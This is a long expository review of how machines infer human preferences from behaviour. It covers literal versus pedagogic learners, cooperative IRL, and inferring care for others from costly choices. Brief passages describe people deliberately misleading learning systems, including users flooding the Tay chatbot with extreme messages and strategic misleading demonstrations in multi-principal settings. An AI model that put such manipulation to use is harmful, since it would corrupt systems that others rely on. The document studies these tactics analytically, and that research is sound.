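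A program trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns the mistakes they make when tired as well as their skill. Some studies suggest that errors are as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no medical algorithm that corrects for this, and the training data typically don't record how long the doctor had been working.

They don't think the inference has to be perfect. Search engines improved when engineers recognised that people click on the top results partly because they are at the top, and adjusted for it. A pantry could likewise treat an empty bag of Doritos as weaker evidence of what someone wants than an empty bag of apples.

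### Which self counts

All of this assumes that Alice is a better authority on her own preferences when she regrets the donuts than when she eats them. Evans and colleagues build this into their model by defining her preference as her reward without discounting. At the door, however, she considered the donuts the better choice.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, defend considered judgement. They use the philosopher John Rawls's term *reflective equilibrium* to mean what a person would choose after carefully processing all the information available at the time. Treating every choice as correct ignores mistakes that people themselves regret. In one survey, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more when they were younger.

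One reply is that considered judgements are biased too. People may give answers that make them look good, and they are often bad at predicting what they will enjoy. Stated preferences can also contain prejudice. When Milli and colleagues reranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Agan and colleagues expected reflection to reduce favouritism, but it may not do so for political groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that practised, automatic responses can beat deliberate ones in predictable situations.

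The other objection is that it is paternalistic for a machine to override what people do in favour of what they ought to want. Ludwig and colleagues accept much of this. They criticise policies that push everyone to save more, because some people will do so by visiting their ageing parents less, and only they know what those visits are worth. They want algorithms that help people decide, as a good financial adviser would. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly suggests that correcting inconsistent preferences over time may be a proper role for an adviser.

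Ludwig and colleagues propose testing whether a choice reflects considered judgement by giving a random sample of people more information and suggestions. People who have already thought carefully should be less likely to change their choice. But this test could mistake a compulsion for a considered judgement, because a smoker may know the risks, keep smoking whatever anyone tells them, and still wish they could stop.

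The precautions people take against their own impulses may be better evidence of their values than either their statements or the impulses. Beth's detour and the owner's small bags of Doritos show which impulses each of them wanted to limit, and a designer who relies on these precautions is still relying on behaviour. A pantry that learned from the decision to buy small bags would have kept buying them.

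### Asking, slowing down and modelling

Asking people is the simplest option, and recent evidence shows that they know things about themselves that their records don't contain. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. For 551 films that members later rated, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and at most 0.59 for the recommenders the researchers trained. The trained recommenders ranked each person's films about as well as that person did, and they did as well or better than members on old films with many ratings.

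But 98.8% of the site's 3 million prompts went unanswered. A designer can use the few answers to learn which kinds of content people engage with more than they want to, and then correct the rankings of all similar content, as Agan and colleagues propose. This works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't. The film study also measured enjoyment, and a smoker who wants to quit may still correctly predict that they will enjoy the next cigarette.

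In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young adults to put together a news feed for an imaginary person, to reduce the temptation to give respectable answers. The participants rated their feeds as more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds used more reliable sources. The researchers had picked people whose behaviour differed from their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common that gap is. Choosing for someone else may also reveal what people think others ought to read.

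A designer can also give more weight to slower decisions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, show that slower decisions aren't necessarily more sincere. They compared the stated values of 715 American X users with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values fairly well (average correlation 0.30), but posts that the algorithm promoted tended to conflict with them (−0.15).

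People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. Replying takes more effort than liking or reposting, but people often reply to argue. The algorithm's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that arguing with a post therefore brings more posts like it, but they didn't test this causally, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 149 people.

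The remaining option is to model habit and judgement as separate influences on the same choice. Suppose someone hands over ten coins in 90 of 100 meetings when hurried and in 50 of 100 when they have time to think. With beta at 0.2, fitting each group separately gives w = 2.1 for the hurried meetings and w = 1.0 for the slower ones. Habit probably affects the slower meetings too, so the learner could treat it as a bonus for handing over the coins, with a smaller bonus when the person has time to think. If the bonus is half as large in the slower meetings, w is −0.1, close to indifference. If it is a quarter as large, w is 0.63.

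The learner can't work out from the choices alone which fraction is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say that psychology has to supply precise models for this, and that most of them don't exist yet. Agan and colleagues suggest using surveys to measure how automatic each kind of behaviour is, which would give the learner a rough figure. Milli and colleagues mention a 2024 system that instead uses return visits to a platform as a sign of whether it served people's considered preferences. That wouldn't work for an addiction, because addicted people also return.

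Habits also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies people whose choices improve with experience, and proves that an observer can recover their preferences in some settings but not others. Its models assume that people either converge on Boltzmann choice or eventually do about as well as the best fixed strategy, so the models don't describe a smoker whose habit is getting stronger.

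## Whether the person is teaching or just acting

People often act differently when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) uses the example of cooking a chicken. Someone making dinner works as efficiently as they safely can, but someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing their hands where the beginner can see, to show that raw chicken mustn't touch the other food. A learner that mistakes the lesson for ordinary cooking may overestimate how much the cook cares about clean hands.

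In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if they just pursue their goal, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions that teach a learner what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

### Grass and pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

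Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is forbidden and sees the person take the pavement. For a literal robot, the probability rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 2/3. For a pedagogic robot, it rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. Avoiding an action is therefore much stronger evidence that it is forbidden when the person is teaching than when they are just acting.

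The same thing happens with the ten coins. Suppose a parent meets the stranger while a child is watching, and wants the child to learn how the parent really feels about strangers. This assumption excludes an indifferent parent who gives to look generous. As in the model Milli and Dragan use in their experiments, we can add a teaching bonus to the parent's reward, equal to 10 coins times the rise in a literal child's belief in the truth. With beta at 0.2, a caring parent hands over the coins 90% of the time instead of 73%, and an indifferent parent does so 4% of the time instead of 12%.

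| What the parent does | Belief in "caring", literal learner | Belief in "caring", pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the coins | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Keeps the coins | 0.23 | 0.09 |

If the parent hadn't noticed the child, the literal column is correct, and a pedagogic learner is too confident whichever way the parent acts.

### Which mistake costs more

The person and the robot can each be literal or pedagogic, which gives four pairings. In the grass example, we can measure the robot's error as the squared difference between the probability it assigns to grass being forbidden and the truth (1 if forbidden, 0 if not), averaged over the two possible rules.

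| Person | Robot | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Mistaking a passer-by for a teacher costs more than four times as much as mistaking a teacher for a passer-by. Milli and Dragan prove that the order of these four pairings, apart from possible ties, is the same in every task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the literal and pedagogic robot. The proof has three lines:

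- R₁ is the best response to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
- H₁ does at least as well as H₀ when the robot is R₀, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
- R₀ is the best response to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

Together these give U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), so a robot that wrongly assumes the person is just acting does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes the person is teaching. This holds even if the person teaches imperfectly, as long as they do no worse by trying to teach than by acting normally.

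The proof compares the two mistakes but doesn't cover how often each happens. With the errors in the table, a pedagogic robot does better on average if more than 60% of people are teaching. But because it is so certain, its model can't explain both choices if the person who took the pavement on Monday walks on the grass on Tuesday.

### How people teach

Ho and colleagues modelled a teacher as someone who chooses a demonstration according to how strongly it would lead a literal observer to the right answer:

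P(demonstration | reward function) ∝ [the observer's belief in that reward function after the demonstration]^α

A higher α means a more careful teacher. For example, someone teaching even numbers could show 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Both are correct, but the repeated 2 could leave a beginner thinking that "even" means "the number 2".

In one experiment, 60 people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Ho and colleagues paid half of them for reaching the goal, and the other half according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal already shows where it is, but the teaching group still more often took routes that ruled out the other goals. They did so in an average of 1.82 out of three relevant rounds, compared with 1.05 for the other group. They also swerved more often on the way to one goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

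Another experiment, also with 60 people, used a grid with a goal worth 10 points and orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half the people just played. The others also earned points for themselves, but they knew that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid. They also knew that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

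The teachers went back and forth over several safe colours. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who just played. Both groups won about the same number of points. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that people were simply doing the task, learned the true rewards better from the teachers. People can therefore help a literal learner by teaching it, as the second line of the proof assumes.

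### Testing the two robots on the same data

Milli and Dragan used data from the coloured-tile experiment to compare the two robots. Each robot guessed from a person's moves which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage, as it did when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulations that followed the teaching model exactly.

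Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the teaching group weren't really teaching. The literal model fit better than the pedagogic model for 89.7% of the people who just played, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When they simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

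This explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one even after losing ten points. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal robot performs better under these too.

They tried to fix the pedagogic robot by assuming that each move came from the teaching model with some probability and from the literal model otherwise. This mixture predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but the robot's guesses about the rewards did not improve.

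Milli and Dragan use nine records of two types of person to show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring its cause. Type A does act 1 twice and act 2 once, while type B does act 2 twice and act 3 four times. One model reproduces these frequencies exactly, and another swaps B's frequencies for acts 2 and 3. The exact model predicts the records better. But if the learner starts with even odds on A and B, the exact model gives the true types a combined probability of 0.125, and the distorted model gives them 0.148. (The paper prints a lower second figure, but its tables give 0.148.) The distorted model identifies the types better only because its error happens to offset the error of assuming even odds when B appears twice as often as A.

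The test has several limits. The tasks were small, with eight equally likely answers, and the teachers believed they were teaching another person, not a robot. They received no feedback, so they couldn't find out what their learner had misunderstood. Someone who has trained the same robot for weeks might teach it more consistently.

### The case for expecting lessons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers should expect experienced users to teach. Making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. It would be more useful to show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat too long. In cooperative IRL, both players receive the human's reward, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

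In one of their examples, a person wants both paperclips and staples. The person can make two items, and then the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who considers only their own two items makes two staples. The robot can then tell only that the person prefers staples, and makes 90 of them, which are worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

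Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that acting as an expert isn't always the best way to teach a robot that assumes the person is doing so. When a paperclip is worth between about 0.45 and 0.55, the person does best to make one of each. This works even if the robot doesn't expect to be taught, because a robot that takes the choice literally concludes that the person values the two equally and makes 50 of each.

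Their simulations support this. A simulated person moved around a grid to show a robot where the rewards were, and the robot learned by ordinary IRL. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better on all three measures of learning when the demonstrations were designed to teach than when they were expert ones. An expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited the other good ones. The robot learned best when it assumed that the person made some errors. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it expected perfect behaviour, too many reward functions fit the same path.

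This is strong evidence that people gain by teaching, but weaker evidence that robots gain by expecting it. Milli and Dragan's proof starts from the robot's gain, and in the grass example expecting teaching reduces the error from 0.06 to 0. To get the full gain, the robot needs an accurate model of how the person teaches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of strategies by assuming that the person and the robot can coordinate perfectly in advance, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Milli and Dragan instead suggest making robots simpler, so that people find them easier to teach.

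### People who teach something other than the truth

Literal and pedagogic robots both assume that the person wants them to reach the right answer, but people who know how a machine learns can use that knowledge for other purposes. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told one group that the algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and another that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

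In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they already did this sort of thing on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too much of it. A literal learner would count a song ignored for this reason as one the person disliked. A pedagogic learner could do better, but it would need a model of how the person thinks the algorithm works.

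People also teach machines how they think others should behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people play a game in which a partner proposed how to split $10 and the player could accept the split or leave both with nothing. Players who believed that their choices would train an AI turned down more unfair offers than players who didn't, even when they knew that only other people would face the trained AI. But players received only 5% of their winnings from one round, so refusing a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

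Suppose that, in the earlier bargaining example, a player's penalty for unequal shares is 20 cents per dollar of the gap. An offer of $2 is then worth $0.80 to them, and they would normally accept it. If they refuse it to teach the AI a lesson, a literal learner that assumes people always choose the option they value most will infer that the penalty is above 33 cents per dollar.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies in which people changed their behaviour to train an AI. According to WashU, the researchers' university, the change persisted after the researchers told participants that the training had stopped.

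People may also misjudge what the machine is looking for. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical when an AI assesses them, because they believe AI gives particular weight to analytical traits.

### Competing for the robot's help

People gain most from misleading the learner when several of them train the same machine and want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people and then acts to maximise the total of their rewards. The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method based on the Boltzmann formula. This method finds a reward function under which the robot's average behaviour has the same features as the average demonstration, so each person can work out how to shift that average.

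Suppose two people train a program to give coins to strangers on their behalf, and it gives the average of the amounts they demonstrate. One wants it to give six coins, and the other has demonstrated a gift of two. The first person should demonstrate a gift of ten, because the average of ten and two is six. The program then learns from a gift of ten coins by someone who thinks six is right. A pedagogic learner would be misled even further, because it would treat the gift as an honest lesson.

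Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can quickly calculate the misleading demonstration that serves them best, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent manipulation. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard also implies that any method of combining people's demonstrations can be manipulated, unless it lets one person decide or limits the outcome to two options. They give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users sent it extreme messages for entertainment, and within a day it was producing racist ones.

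They propose learning from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. For example, three people might vote on three options, with a tie settled at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and third of these, one vote each. An honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win and is worth 0.4, so the voter lies. If the voter also has to live with the option they vote for, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so they vote honestly. Over all possible sets of values, adding this consequence reduces the share of voters who could gain by lying from 1/3 to 1/9.

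The protection depends on how much the demonstration matters to the person compared with what the robot does afterwards. In a small simulated grid, the misleading person became honest only when the demonstration counted for about 100 times as much. For most robots the demonstration counts for less than what follows, because training is short and they then act for years. An earlier draft of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* notes that the weight on the demonstration falls as the robot acts more often. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences, but they didn't test this.

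### When to treat behaviour as a lesson

The literal reading is the obvious choice for logs of ordinary behaviour, since most people in them don't know that a machine will learn from them. Treating behaviour as a lesson makes sense when the person knows about the learner and has no reason to mislead it. Even then, a designer should allow for people who aren't teaching. If 70% of people are teaching, the probability that grass is forbidden after a walk on the pavement should be 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.87, between the literal reading's 2/3 and the pedagogic reading's 1. Milli and Dragan's repair failed, which is a reason not to expect much from this adjustment without data on how the people being observed teach.

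The newer experiments by Cen, Treiman, Goergen and their colleagues measure whether people change their behaviour for a machine, but they don't compare ways of interpreting that behaviour. Milli and Dragan's comparison comes from a single experiment with about 60 people. Recent methods still use the literal model. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, treats demonstrations as Boltzmann choices, with a separate beta for each feature. It then tells the person which features the demonstrations left unclear and asks for more. A designer who asks for a demonstration in this way at least knows that the person is trying to teach.

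Another option is to compare how people act before and after they learn about the machine. The earlier records must predate any training, because people may keep acting differently after it ends. People should also be able to refuse to have these records used. Suppose a parent hands over the coins in 73 meetings out of 100 before hearing about the program, and in 90 out of 100 afterwards. A literal learner that sees only the later meetings will estimate w at 2.1. A learner that sees both sets can attribute the extra 17 gifts to teaching and keep its estimate at 1.5.

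## Reading care for others from costly choices

The gift of ten coins is evidence of caring because the giver loses them. With the same two kinds of person and beta at 0.2, a gift of one coin raises the learner's belief in "caring" only from 0.50 to 0.54, while a gift of ten raises it to 0.86. An indifferent person gives away a single coin 45% of the time, because the loss is so small that the choice is nearly random. The same person gives away ten coins only 12% of the time.

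### What a price reveals

The stranger also gains more from ten coins than from one, so those two gifts differ in both cost and benefit. In the next table, the stranger always gains ten coins and only the giver's loss changes. The loss might be 1 if someone else pays for most of the gift, or 20 if delivering the coins takes a lot of trouble.

| Giver's loss | Indifferent person gives | Caring person gives | Belief in "caring" after a gift | Belief in "caring" after a refusal |
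|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

When someone gives up a lot to help another person, that is good evidence that they care. Refusing to help is good evidence that they don't care only if helping would have taken little. A refusal to lose 20 coins is weak evidence, because a caring person would usually refuse too. *Social Norms Offer Explanation for Inconsistent Effects of Incentives on Prosocial Behavior* (2021) uses an economic model by Bénabou and Tirole with the same pattern. In the model, when nobody rewards helping, whether a person helps depends only on their inner motivation and how much they must give up. Most people will help someone who has tripped and fallen, but only the most strongly motivated will give help that demands a great deal of them.

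If the person chooses perfectly and nothing else depends on the choice, the price also sets a bound on w. They give only if the stranger's gain, b, is worth at least as much to them as their own loss, c:

w × b ≥ c, so w ≥ c ÷ b

Someone who gives up ten coins so that a stranger gains ten must have a w of at least 1. Someone who refuses a trade has w ≤ c ÷ b, so a series of choices with different ratios of c to b can give both a lower and an upper bound on w. Psychologists call this quantity a *welfare trade-off ratio*. *Why Motive Matters*, an article on how people judge criminals' aims, describes how researchers measure it by asking, for example, whether you would rather have $5 or have your friend get $10, then raising your amount to $10 and $15. A person who chooses the friend's $10 in the first two cases but not the third has a w between 1 and 1.5.

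A long list of questions is slow, and a short one only places w within a wide range. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) replaces the list with a slider that offers a continuous range of splits, designed so that each position is the best choice for exactly one value of w. For example, if giving the stranger s coins costs the giver s² ÷ 20 coins, each extra coin costs more than the last, and the giver does best to stop at s = 10w. Someone who stops at 15 therefore has a w of 1.5.

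People don't choose perfectly, so the bound tends to hold but isn't guaranteed. If a learner starts with equal probabilities that w is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, observing one gift of ten coins raises its probability that w is at least 1 from 0.60 to 0.84.

The bound depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, so a larger gift can be weaker evidence of caring. *When giving more makes you look worse* argues that a Bayesian observer can think less of someone who gives more. In the coin example, if a charity multiplies donations by ten, a person who donates two coins gives the stranger 20. The learner's belief in "caring" then reaches only 0.71, compared with 0.86 for someone who hands over ten of their own coins.

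The cost of a gift depends on how much the giver minds losing it. If a rich person minds losing ten coins no more than most people mind losing one, their gift of ten raises the belief only to 0.68, as in the top row of the table. A cost is also evidence of what someone values only if they know about it. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of infants, gives the example of a parent who chases a child along the edge of a cliff. The parent knowingly accepts the danger, which shows how much they value the child's safety. The child doesn't know about the danger, so an observer can't conclude that the child thinks anything up there is worth the risk.

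The learner's prior also matters, and one half is high. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, estimated that most people care about a stranger's money but give their own about nine times as much weight. This corresponds to a w of roughly 0.11, far below the caring person's 1.5. If only one person in twenty has a w of 1.5, a gift of ten coins raises the learner's belief that the giver is caring to 0.24, rather than the 0.86 reached from a prior of one half. A learner with a realistic prior should therefore take other explanations for a large gift seriously.

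### How people reason from effort

Researchers who study how people understand each other call this kind of reasoning the *naive utility calculus*. The idea is that we expect others to choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost, and we infer what they want from their choices. This is an everyday form of IRL, and it appears to start early in life.

Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants animated characters who reached two goals equally often but worked harder for one. MIT's *How badly do you want something* describes one such character, a red ball that decides whether to leap over an obstacle to reach a blue cartoon character. The infants expected each character to prefer the goal it had worked harder for. Researchers can measure such expectations because infants tend to look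 longer at events that surprise them.

Liu and colleagues got the same result when the extra effort came from a higher barrier, a wider gap or a steeper slope. The infants were therefore probably tracking something abstract, such as force, rather than a single visual feature such as height. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for 10.3 seconds on average when a character took a needlessly hard route to its goal, and for 8.1 seconds when it took the easy one.

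These experiments show that people infer value from cost, but they do not show that these inferences are correct. They also measure only how much someone wants a goal, while judging how much someone cares for others also depends on how much the other person gains. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* found that toddlers seem to take this gain into account, but the paper offers two explanations. The toddlers may have thought that the character with the harder task needed more help, or they may have inferred from its effort that it wanted its goal more. A designer who wants to estimate w has the same difficulty, because the stranger's gain, b, is often as hard to observe as the giver's motives.

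Adults also consider the relationship between the people involved. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, split the cost of doing something together into physical effort and discomfort:

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here, *risk* is how much the act exposes two people to each other, I is how intimate they are on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. Suppose eating from the same burrito has a risk of 10, and γ is 1. Two near-strangers (I = 0.1) would then feel a discomfort of 9, and a couple (I = 0.9) a discomfort of 1. Someone who sees two people share a burrito can therefore infer that they are close. The inference is weaker if the food truck was about to shut, because sharing may have been the only way for both to eat.

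In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model captured participants' judgements of the desires, surroundings and relationships of characters in short stories. Chen and colleagues used language models to list what else the characters could have done and to rate each option, so researchers didn't have to write the options by hand. The experiments compare the model with people's judgements of fictional characters, so they can't show whether either would judge real people correctly.

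### Learning to share from players of a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of whether a machine can learn concern for others from costly behaviour. They argue that no single moral code suits every culture, and that a machine should learn the values of the community it works in by observing people, as children do. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic on average.

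The participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks worked in separate halves of a kitchen and had separate scores. Each soup needed three onions and earned 10 points. The left cook had onions close to the stove, while the right cook had to walk much further. The left cook could help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, but this took time away from their own soups. Each participant played three 60-second rounds, starting on the left. The other cook was a computer program, although the participants didn't know this. When the program was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

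In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Oliveira and colleagues then cut the first-round recordings into short traces, each running from when a player picked up an onion to when the player put it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. The learner described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as the player's position relative to the stove and whether the other cook had an onion.

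The learning method was maximum-entropy deep IRL, a version of maximum-entropy IRL in which a neural network calculates the reward. It repeats a loop:

- train a program to play the game for the current reward
- compare how often the program and the people reach each situation
- raise the reward for situations that people reached more often, and lower it for those they reached less often

The researchers did this separately for the Latino, White, sharing and non-sharing traces, then read off the value each resulting program assigned to particular features. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot is worth 1, the program trained on Latino players assigned 0.27 to the other cook having an onion, and the one trained on White players assigned 0.08.

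The researchers measured each program's altruism by dividing the average reward along a typical sharing path by the average reward along a typical cooking path. The program trained only on sharing scored highest, followed by the programs trained on Latino players, on White players and on traces with no sharing. The researchers then changed the layout of the kitchen in six ways, so that sharing sometimes took fewer steps than cooking and sometimes more. In every layout, without further training, the program trained on Latino players scored higher than the one trained on White players.

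The last test used a different task, in which the program had 5 units of money and another agent had 2. Both paid unpredictable expenses, and occasionally the program received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units while the other agent received 2. At each of 100 steps, the program could keep its money or donate one unit. Oliveira and colleagues reused the weights from the game, replacing "the other cook has an onion" with "the other agent has money". The program with the Latino weights donated more often than the one with the White weights, and both tended to donate when they had plenty and the other agent had nothing.

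### What the shared onions are evidence of

The programs reproduced a real difference in behaviour, and the learned rewards produced sensible choices in a new task, which a copied policy couldn't have done. But this is weak evidence that the group values strangers more, mainly because participants gave up so little by sharing. They lost a few seconds of play, worth at most about a third of a soup, and the soup was worth nothing outside the game because they received $2 for about ten minutes whatever their score. A player who didn't care about the score could share for any reason, and we can then learn almost nothing about w from the cost-to-benefit bound. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the group difference might change if sharing cost money.

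Some participants may also have shared because of the repeated call for help. Everyone heard it, but some people may find such requests harder to ignore, and a learner with no feature for the request will mistake their discomfort for concern. The researchers also didn't measure what participants believed or intended, so the learner can't distinguish a generous player from one who thought sharing was part of the instructions.

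It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from culture. About 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and the two groups differed in their politics. Both gender and politics were related to sharing. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Most of the variation was therefore between people with similar backgrounds, so a machine that treated someone as a typical member of their group would often be wrong about them.

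The learned weights differ more between the two groups than their behaviour does. Latino players shared 1.7 times as many onions per soup as White players, but the weight learned from Latino players is 3.4 times as large. The two ratios need not match, since a small change in reward can produce a large or a small change in behaviour. However, a machine that uses the weights in another task may widen the gap between the groups.

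The donation test is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers matched onions to money by hand, and this matching is the hardest part of applying a value to a new situation. The reward counts only whether each agent has any money, not how much. Once the program's balance is safely above zero, giving away a unit barely lowers its own reward, so even a very small weight on the other agent gives it a reason to donate. No people played the donation game or the new kitchen layouts. We know that the programs generalised consistently, but not that Latino or White players would have made the same choices. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and warn that a machine that learns from a community could learn the community's prejudices.

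### Reputation, favours and pressure

People have many reasons to give that have nothing to do with the recipient's welfare. In the coin model, we can add them all up as a single number m, the extra benefit the giver gets from handing over the coins:

reward for giving − reward for keeping = −c + w × b + m

Suppose friends are watching and the person values their admiration at 10 coins. One gift then raises the belief in "caring" only to 0.66, the same as in the robbery where refusing cost 10, because only the difference between the two options counts. As with that threat, a learner that leaves out m will overestimate w, here by m ÷ b.

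Hope of a return favour works the same way. If the giver thinks there is an even chance that the stranger will one day repay them with 20 coins, the gift is worth an extra 10 to them. The cooking game shows how strong such motives can be. In the second round, participants worked on the harder side of the kitchen, and the program on the other side shared its onions with half of them and never with the rest. Those who had received help shared twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while the others hardly changed. The participants who had been helped may have been repaying their partner or may have decided that sharing was normal in this game. The researchers avoided part of this problem by training on the first round, before anyone had received help.

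Pressure to share can produce generous behaviour without any concern for the recipient. *Altruism and the pressure to share*, which reports laboratory evidence from Tanzania, models a person who loses something whenever her gift differs from the amount she considers socially fair:

reward = e − y − k × |y − f|

Here, e is the money she has, y is what she gives, f is the fair amount and k, which is above 1, is how much she minds giving more or less than that. The fair amount depends partly on her own preferences and partly on social norms and what she thinks the other person expects. Suppose she has ten coins, thinks three would be fair, and has a k of 2. Giving nothing is worth 10 − 6 = 4, giving three is worth 7, and giving everything is worth −14, so she gives three. Because each coin she gives up goes to someone else, the bound implies that her w is at least 1, even though the recipient's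 welfare doesn't appear in her reward.

Some people give because they dislike having more than others. Stanley and colleagues point out that dividing a fixed sum can't separate this motive from concern for the recipient, because every coin given helps the recipient and narrows the gap. If a person with ten coins gives five to a stranger who has none, the gift is worth −5 + 7.5 = 2.5 to a caring giver with w = 1.5. It is worth the same to a giver with w = 0 who loses 0.75 for each coin they have more than the stranger, because the gift removes a gap of ten coins.

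### Designs that separate the motives

The designer has to vary both the price of giving and the amount the stranger gains. If the stranger always gains 10 coins, the highest price a person will pay is 10w + m, and varying the price can only measure that total, not w and m separately. Suppose someone will give up to 15 coins when the stranger gains 10, and up to 20 when the stranger gains 20. The stranger's extra 10 coins were worth 5 to the giver, so w is 0.5 and m is 10. A learner that saw only the choices where the stranger gains 10, and ignored m, would have estimated w at 1.5.

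This calculation assumes that m stays the same, which is doubtful for reputation, because people admire larger gifts more. An anonymous gift is then a better test. If the same person will pay only 5 coins to give a stranger 10 when nobody can find out, then having an audience accounted for the other 10 coins they were willing to pay before. Anonymity also removes any hope of a return favour, provided that the two people won't meet again. It doesn't remove the wish to think well of oneself, and a person who knows that a machine is learning from the gift is still, in a sense, being watched.

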